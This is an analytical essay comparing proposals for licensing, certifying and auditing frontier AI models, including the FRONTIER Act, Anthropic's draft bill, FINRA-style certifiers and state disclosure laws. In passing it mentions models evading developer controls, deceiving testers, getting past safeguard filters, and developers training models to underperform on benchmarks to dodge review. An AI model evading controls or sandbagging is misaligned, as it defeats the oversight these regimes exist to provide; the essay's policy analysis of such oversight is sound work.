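
The suspicion grew in October 2026, when Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's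 controls. The word "imminent" is a poor fit for biological weapons, because an attacker might need months of laboratory work after getting a model's advice, and officials would struggle to prove at the time of release that an attack was close.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

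Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework and called them "sensible policies". That reply is only partly convincing, because the framework offered court enforcement as one of several options, while the draft made it the department's only one. In June, Anthropic had also suggested exploring licences for evaluators, but the draft let them certify themselves. Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted a rigorous federal regime. By Hashim's account, the draft would override state frontier AI laws without letting the department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. He did credit the draft with good provisions on company security and automated research.

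After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". This doesn't make the June framework a bad proposal, but legislators who borrow from it should look especially closely at the clauses that limit the agency, because the company's interest is strongest there.

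### Other American proposals

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in the same month as Anthropic. The blueprint appears to be *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In a markup of that document, the Institute for Security and Technology describes its centrepiece as a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. Even a well-staffed CAISI could only warn other officials, who would need separate power to stop the model.

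The institute also worries about undefined terms. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. Anthropic's framework defines a "critical safety incident", but the definition depends on phrases such as "materially increased" risk, and companies and officials could argue over what those mean for just as long.

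Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to have their models tested by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer could not deploy a model without taking part in the programme and handing over what the department requests. But a model that did badly could still go on sale, because the ban applies only to developers who refuse the test. The bill leaves the consequences of a bad result to a later plan for Congress.

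Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system under a new regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Independent organisations would do the testing, and no developer could release an advanced model without approval. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He also liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies.

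Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models became more capable and require meaningful human oversight of the company's research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Of the five proposals here, only this one would clearly control what a company does with a model before any customer sees it.

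| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | One of four violations, after which the agency or a court may bar the developer's further models |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nothing in the test itself; CAISI cannot block a model |
| Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | The developer's refusal to take part |
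| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The absence of government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | A decision by the Commerce Secretary |

Penalties also vary. The Risk Evaluation Act would fine a developer at least $1 million for each day of violation. At the minimum rate, that comes to $365 million a year, which the largest companies might accept as a cost of doing business. Anthropic proposes fines that scale with global revenue and rise with repeated violations, which avoids this weakness. The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties for violations and make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the MONITOR Act, the main sanction is refusal to approve a model's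 release, because a company cannot earn anything from a model it cannot release.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills before Congress in December, but they think it would start too slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would lack the standards and routine tests meant to guide such orders. Supporters of a statute complained about roughly the same situation in the summer of 2026.

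### Existing rules in China and the European Union

China has required something close to approval since August 2023. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The company tests the model itself or hires a tester, then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials may also run their own tests. If a company breaks the rules, officials can warn it, order corrections or suspend the service.

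A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets pass marks, which American proposals lack. Testers sample questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Fixed pass marks make the test quick to run and easy to repeat. China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, which shows that a large country can process many models this way.

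However, the Chinese test mostly concerns what people may read. The standard sorts unacceptable content into five groups, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and none is devoted to biological weapons. The rule does not cover models that a company keeps for research or internal use. China has therefore shown that a government can administer an approval system, but not that such a system can detect a catastrophic risk. The Chinese system also gives critics a real example of officials refusing models for political reasons, which is why American supporters work so hard to have the list of risks set in statute.

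The European Union requires similar safety work but does not require approval before release. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 names four risks for developers to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code send a report to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release, but they do not have to wait for a reply.

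Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to act after a model is released. It can demand information, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The timing is similar to that in Anthropic's framework, but the Commission can investigate without waiting for an outside evaluator to find a danger.

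### Whether US courts would uphold an approval rule

Mark and Scher expect American courts to uphold an approval scheme that Congress has authorised. They are probably right, but much depends on how Congress writes the law. A developer's best argument would be that requiring approval is a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before publication, which US courts very rarely permit.

Older court cases about software support both sides. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down a licence requirement for exporting encryption source code, partly because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting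 a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A model's weights seem more like the DVD program, since they are billions of numbers that people don't read for ideas.

A developer might have a better case arguing that the model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida trial judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Other judges may disagree, and a rule about biology would then be harder to defend, because courts are strictest about rules that depend on the content of speech. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The government would have a stronger argument than it had in *Holder* against a product that coached people through making a weapon.

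The approval procedure may matter as much as the subject of the rule. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that such a censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and carry the burden of proof there. If judges applied this test to AI models, the Romney group's bill would be vulnerable, because a developer could spend 270 days in reviews and appeals inside the Commerce Department. Anthropic's court-enforcement option in the October draft would fit the test well, so it would make the law easier to defend, even though it made a dangerous model harder to stop. Congress could keep the court's role but drop the clauses that tell a judge to disregard the agency's expertise and consider only the harm of blocking a model, since *Freedman* requires neither.

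Requiring developers to publish reports also carries some legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer might make the same objection to publishing its opinion of how dangerous its models are, although a report on technical hazards is closer to an ordinary product warning.

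Administrative law is mainly an obstacle for officials who act without a clear statute. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. If officials tried to build a general approval system out of older powers, such as export controls, they would face legal challenges based on both decisions. Congress could solve that problem by passing a new act that explicitly grants the power.

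The agency would still have to justify each refusal with evidence and reasons that a judge could follow. A refusal would be much easier to defend if the agency could show that the model had failed a published standard on one of four named risks than if it had concluded, after the holistic review that Third Way wants, that the model was not safe to release.

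## The case for independent certifiers under public supervision

An agency that has to defend each refusal in court needs staff who can find out what a model can do and explain the evidence to a judge. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. A private body could pay that salary and, with a suitable statute, could replace outdated tests faster than an agency bound by ordinary federal rulemaking.

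People who favour independent certifiers therefore want private specialists to write the tests and examine the models, while a public agency approves the rules, hears appeals and can remove a certifier that does bad work. Public supervision is essential because few people would accept a finding about pandemic risk from a group of AI companies, and because US courts don't let private rules bind anyone without government approval.

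CAISI's recent history supports the argument about staff. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agency's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the Trump administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that won't hire people from the leading companies excludes many of those who know the models best. A private certifier could hire them, though it would have to show that they no longer favoured their old employers.

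A private certifier would also make it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons, provided the president could not fire its board members. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, according to Gadinis (2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). Thomas concludes that independence now has to come from a private board of this kind. But the president can still fire whoever runs the supervising agency, and that agency must be able to overrule the private body, so some political risk remains in any lawful version of this arrangement.

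### How FINRA works

Most of these proposals start from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded by an industry to set and enforce that industry's rules under government supervision. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and they pay fees that depend on their revenue, staff and trading.

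FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. FINRA's staff examine firms and bring cases against those that break the rules, and a firm that loses can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to a federal court. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

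### The Hassabis and Google proposals

Thomas first proposed a version of FINRA for AI in April 2026. Google published its own version in June, called FARO, which would cover foreign as well as American models. Thomas reports that Google's long-term aim is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the idea famous with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which calls for a standards body with federal oversight and substantial funding, mostly from industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent members should hold the majority and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. By early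 December it did not exist, and an executive order to create one had stalled.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities. A developer could avoid review by training a model to do badly on the benchmarks, which would not work if the threshold were based on compute.

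Developers of frontier models would at first share them voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. The body would test for biological and cyber capabilities, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. Thirty days is enough time to ask a model thousands of questions, but too short for most trials in which volunteers learn laboratory procedures. The body would consult the companies on its early tests, though Hassabis wants it to develop its own secret tests so that nobody can train for them.

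Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, which would make the scheme in effect a licence. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, told Kahn's publication that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear, precise plan for making the scheme compulsory. He is right to ask for one, since the companies would help to run the body and could keep finding reasons why the tests were not ready.

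The leaders of several technology companies welcomed the essay, as did David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, who preferred its proposal to direct government regulation. Their support makes the idea easier to enact but doesn't show that it would work, because companies would welcome a weak regulator as readily as a competent one.

Thomas supplies much of the missing detail. Member companies would jointly elect the industry governors, so that no company had a seat of its own, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority approval from both groups. The supervising agency could order the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. Without that threat, Thomas expects the companies to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute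 and then stop.

A single body would also hold the secrets of every leading developer. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that such a body would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. FINRA has never had to protect anything comparable, so copying its structure would not solve this problem.

### Competing verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

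In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department license several independent verification organisations, which would compete for developers' business. According to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic had already proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023, in which a government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting them.

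Only "very large" developers would need a licensed verifier. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

1. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and gives it unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff.
2. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the company's safety plan and precautions are adequate. The company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receive the report at the same time.
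3. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will carry out any recommended corrections. The verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model.

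A verifier may hire specialists for part of the work but remains responsible for the result. One without biologists, for example, could bring in a biosecurity group. The assessments also cover models that a company uses only internally. They do not have to precede a release, so a company could launch a model between two reports. The verifier would certify the company's precautions in general rather than approve each model.

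A smaller company would need only a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety plan, and only if it had spent $1 billion or more on AI and earned over $50 million in those three years. Such an audit is much easier to do, but a company with a weak plan could pass it.

The verifier would have to apply the bill's odd standard, which calls precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that greatly sped up drug research might therefore pass despite a considerable chance of helping someone start an epidemic. Biologists can test whether a model would give a novice such help, but they have no special ability to forecast its benefits to the economy, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same laboratory results.

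The bill is also weaker than it first appears. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or missing a report, but leaving a risk at an unacceptable level is not a listed offence. The Under Secretary could write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory. Unless those were strong, a company could respond to an unfavourable report on time, do too little about the risk and avoid a fine. The emergency power would apply only if the risk was imminent.

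The July bill differs from the sponsors' June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the June draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, and every large developer would have needed one. The July bill gives the licensing to the Under Secretary and requires the full assessment only of very large companies. It also overrides fewer state laws. The June draft had a section on whistleblower protection, but the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. This is a serious omission in a scheme built on inspection, because an employee may know about documents that a verifier never thought to request.

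OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was still in committee at the start of that month.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but the audits do not begin until 2028. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the June federal draft as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea. The federal bill could also prevent the Illinois audits from ever taking place. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws that the bill's preemption clause targets. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the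 first licence to hire a verifier. The federal assessments might therefore start later than the state audits they replaced.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

Companies have begun to admit outside evaluators without waiting for a law. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, spent a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four companies, according to Gadinis. On 15 October Anthropic announced a longer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

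OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

| Evaluator | What it may see | Who publishes | What the company may do to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Require narrow redactions |
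| The four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | The assessors | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as the assessment needs them | The developer, within 30 days | Redact trade secrets, security details and a few other categories, and explain why |

These arrangements show that close access is practical, which companies might otherwise have denied. Anthropic's arrangement also addresses one complaint in the Council on Foreign Relations article, that evaluators got access one release at a time, at the company's discretion. But the comparison with bank examiners makes the oversight of both companies sound stronger than it is. A bank can't send its examiner away, and the examiner's agency can punish the bank, whereas METR and the other evaluators are there because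 the companies invited them.

Some redactions are necessary because a biology evaluation contains details that nobody should publish, such as the exact request that got past a filter. But a company that may remove those details could also remove the sentence explaining how easily the evaluator found them, and a reader could not tell the difference. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could read the full report and decide whether a redaction went too far. Neither voluntary arrangement, as the companies announced it, gives a public official that role.

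### Who pays the certifier

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. The agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this the closest parallel to AI companies paying their own evaluators. Even without bribery, an analyst who knows that a client can go elsewhere has a reason to give that client the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear.

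FINRA also depends on the firms it regulates, although they can't take their business to a rival. Kahn collects several complaints about the results. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms, though at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG works for people who sue brokers, so it has an interest in finding lax regulation, but Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he ran enforcement himself.

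Reformers want industry to keep funding certifiers, but without the funding depending on what the certifiers find. Gadinis recommends international accounting standards as a model. A committee of the accounting profession wrote these standards from 1973. The SEC would not recognise them until the committee changed, and in 2001 the profession separated the standard-setting board from its funders. Board members took full-time posts, gave up their links to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. The United States later did something similar for its own accounting board. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies have had to pay that board a fee, even if they dislike a new standard.

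Accounting solves only part of the problem, because companies cannot choose the standard but still choose and pay the auditor who applies it. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a similar split for AI, in which industry money would fund shared testing equipment but not the definition of "safe".

Thomas would fund his whole organisation through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to users. The law would set a minimum rate to prevent underfunding and a maximum rate to limit the body's growth. This pooled funding is better than charging developers directly, because no developer could cut the budget after an unfavourable finding. It wouldn't remove the industry's influence altogether, since some companies, such as Google, both sell computing power and build frontier models.

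### Choosing the easiest certifier

When there are several certifiers, a developer can look for the one most likely to pass its model. King sees mostly benefits in this competition. He argues that developers will avoid certifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive, and that those doing biased or shoddy work will lose their licences. But developers will also want to avoid certifiers that are thorough and strict. Competition may therefore not make inspections better, because the customer is the company being inspected and may not want a rigorous one.

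Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, also relies on the threat that the government can withdraw a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice. This threat works well for frequent failures but badly for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose a careful verifier's client has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and a careless verifier's client has three times that chance. After ten years, the careful verifier has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one 97 per cent, so their records will almost certainly look identical.

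Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke the verifier's licence if it ignored its own testing plan or let its methods become obsolete. Regular surprise checks would probably do more to keep verifiers honest than the distant prospect of revocation after an attack. The bill permits these checks but does not require any particular number.

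The text leaves the rules on conflicts of interest largely to regulations. For the simpler yearly audit, it forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result. It contains no express ban on payment by result for the licensed verifiers, who have the more important job, though the Under Secretary could add one. The verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, they might find no insurer willing to cover them against a pandemic. But immunity removes one of the few financial penalties for carelessness, which makes the official checks more important.

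Licensing still offers some protection. An official can reject an applicant that has no biologists or depends on one company for its income, whereas under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators would have certified themselves. But a licence sets a minimum, and a developer can pick the most lenient verifier that meets it.

A government could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The experiment instead assigned some of them auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, other inspectors rechecked some of their readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.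 They were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their inspectors. It is weaker evidence for random assignment alone, because the researchers changed several things at once. An inspector can also remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but there is no similarly simple way to recheck a judgement about catastrophic risk. Random assignment also needs enough qualified organisations, and there are few. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Choosing at random among three or four verifiers would still stop a company from picking the most lenient, but each verifier would soon know every major developer's secrets.

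A single body like the one Hassabis wants would keep companies from shopping for a lenient certifier. But with nowhere else to go, they would have more reason to influence its board, budget and tests. The choice between the two designs depends partly on which kind of pressure officials are better at noticing. Pressure on one board is easier to watch than private negotiations between several verifiers and their clients, but if the single body becomes lenient, there is no rival to replace it.

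### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

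A House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

Critics of private certification see the same danger in AI. Supporters can fairly reply that the FAA had delegated its work to Boeing's own staff. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have to show its independence from the AI industry and would send its findings to the government and the company at the same time. METR's staff at Anthropic answer to METR, which puts them in a better position than Boeing's representatives, although people who spend months among a company's employees may come to share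 their outlook.

Supporters can also point out that a fully public system was never the realistic alternative to delegation. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. When Congress reformed the system in 2020, it kept delegation but gave the FAA the power to approve the individual representatives who do the delegated work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

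For AI, the most relevant part of the warning concerns the supervisor. FAA engineers did not understand how powerful the software had become, so they did not know what to ask. An Under Secretary without biologists and AI engineers would be in the same position when a verifier reported that a model's safeguards were adequate. The government would need far fewer experts to check the verifiers than to replace them, but it would still have to hire some at civil service salaries. King therefore wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, and notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for it. That would pay for 100 engineers at Thomas's figure of $1 million each, if the law allowed the government to pay that much.

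## The case against a licence

Officials who supervise private certifiers would still need to know what a safe model looks like. Opponents of licensing doubt that anyone knows this yet. They would let companies release models without permission and deal with the dangers through disclosure, lawsuits, rules for particular uses, and better public defences. Several work at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that favours free markets. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan favour some of the same remedies for different reasons. They expect AI to transform society and want institutions to change a great deal in response.

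### Whether a regulator could know enough

A trial on a few thousand patients is a good guide to how a drug will affect the next one because the drug's chemistry is fixed, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and on whatever people type. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) doubts that a government programme could certify a model as safe, since developers have complete access to their own models and still cannot stop them from inventing facts. He borrows a distinction from his AEI colleague Bronwyn Howell between risk, which has a probability that someone can estimate, and uncertainty, which covers failures that nobody has thought of, and he puts AI in the second category.

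Lyons's argument is a convincing objection to a general finding of safety, such as the holistic evaluation that Third Way wants. It is weaker against a certificate that covers only biology, because a tester can measure uplift without predicting every answer the model might give. The argument is somewhat stronger when the tester evaluates safeguards, because a filter that has blocked 10,000 dangerous requests may still miss one worded in a way nobody tried. Someone also has to decide how much uplift is too much, because experiments can't settle that question.

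### Delay, competition and political pressure

Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, points out that developers often release new models within months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Nobody has proposed a review of that length for AI, but even the 90 days in the Romney group's bill would be a large part of a model's time at the frontier. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, which hurts patients with one disease, because it might slow medical research, the search for security flaws and much else at once. However, the previous model would normally stay on sale during a review, so users would miss only the new model's improvements for those three months.

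Lyons also thinks licences protect established companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb compliance costs more easily than a start-up can, and a licence that pushes every product towards the same specification leaves fewer ways to compete. He says economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. An exemption for small developers would answer part of this objection, depending on which developers qualified.

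The most serious objection concerns political power. Anthropic had a dispute with the US Department of War in 2026, and Castro asks how it would have gone if the government could easily have held up every commercial release the company planned. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, expects conditions for approval to widen from one administration to the next. Officials might first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask a company to explain "why your model disagrees with federal policy". Listing the risks in the statute would make this harder, though a hostile official could still be slow or unreasonable about a listed risk.

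Some opponents of licensing still want Congress to legislate. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) considers drug-style approval deeply flawed but thinks the informal review that the White House ran in 2026 was in some ways worse. Officials restricted Anthropic's models without publishing a standard or an expert evaluation, and the company had to negotiate in private to get the restrictions lifted. A formal regulator would have had to give public reasons and allow an appeal. Londoño therefore wants a statute that covers only significant risks and puts firm limits on officials. If he is right, blocking a licensing law is not enough to keep politics out of AI, because the government interfered with releases when no such law existed.

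### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Legislators have adopted disclosure as the alternative to a licence. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom turned to a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. By then, bills in California, New York and Michigan were putting more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a pared-down successor to SB 1047.

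SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* lists four duties. A developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to that office. The law also protects certain employees who raise concerns. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including through expert-level help with a biological weapon.

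New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) took its final form in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states require identical frameworks and reports, so a company can write them once. The laws differ in other ways. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a statement about identity and ownership that large developers must file in New York, and a fee that funds the office handling it. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* adds that only the state can enforce the act, so victims cannot sue under it.

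| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
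| Registration and fee | None | Both |
| Who enforces the law | The Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California also sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for developers to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

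These laws are meant to prevent harm by making a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date, California's Attorney General can fine it even if nobody has been hurt. Rivals, journalists and customers can also read the framework and ask why one company tests less than another. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. He is more willing than Lyons to put a legal duty on developers before any harm occurs.

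### What the disclosure laws leave unchecked

A company that makes few commitments has few it can violate. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company with the full duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom himself as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The group objects most to the lack of any systematic way to verify compliance. It expects the Attorney General to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

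Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is carrying out the law. They see it as a way to collect evidence. Governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, and governments that wait may leave people exposed, so California lets companies design their own precautions while it learns which ones work. If the scheme succeeds, it will reduce the ignorance that Lyons gives as a reason not to license. But they say California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

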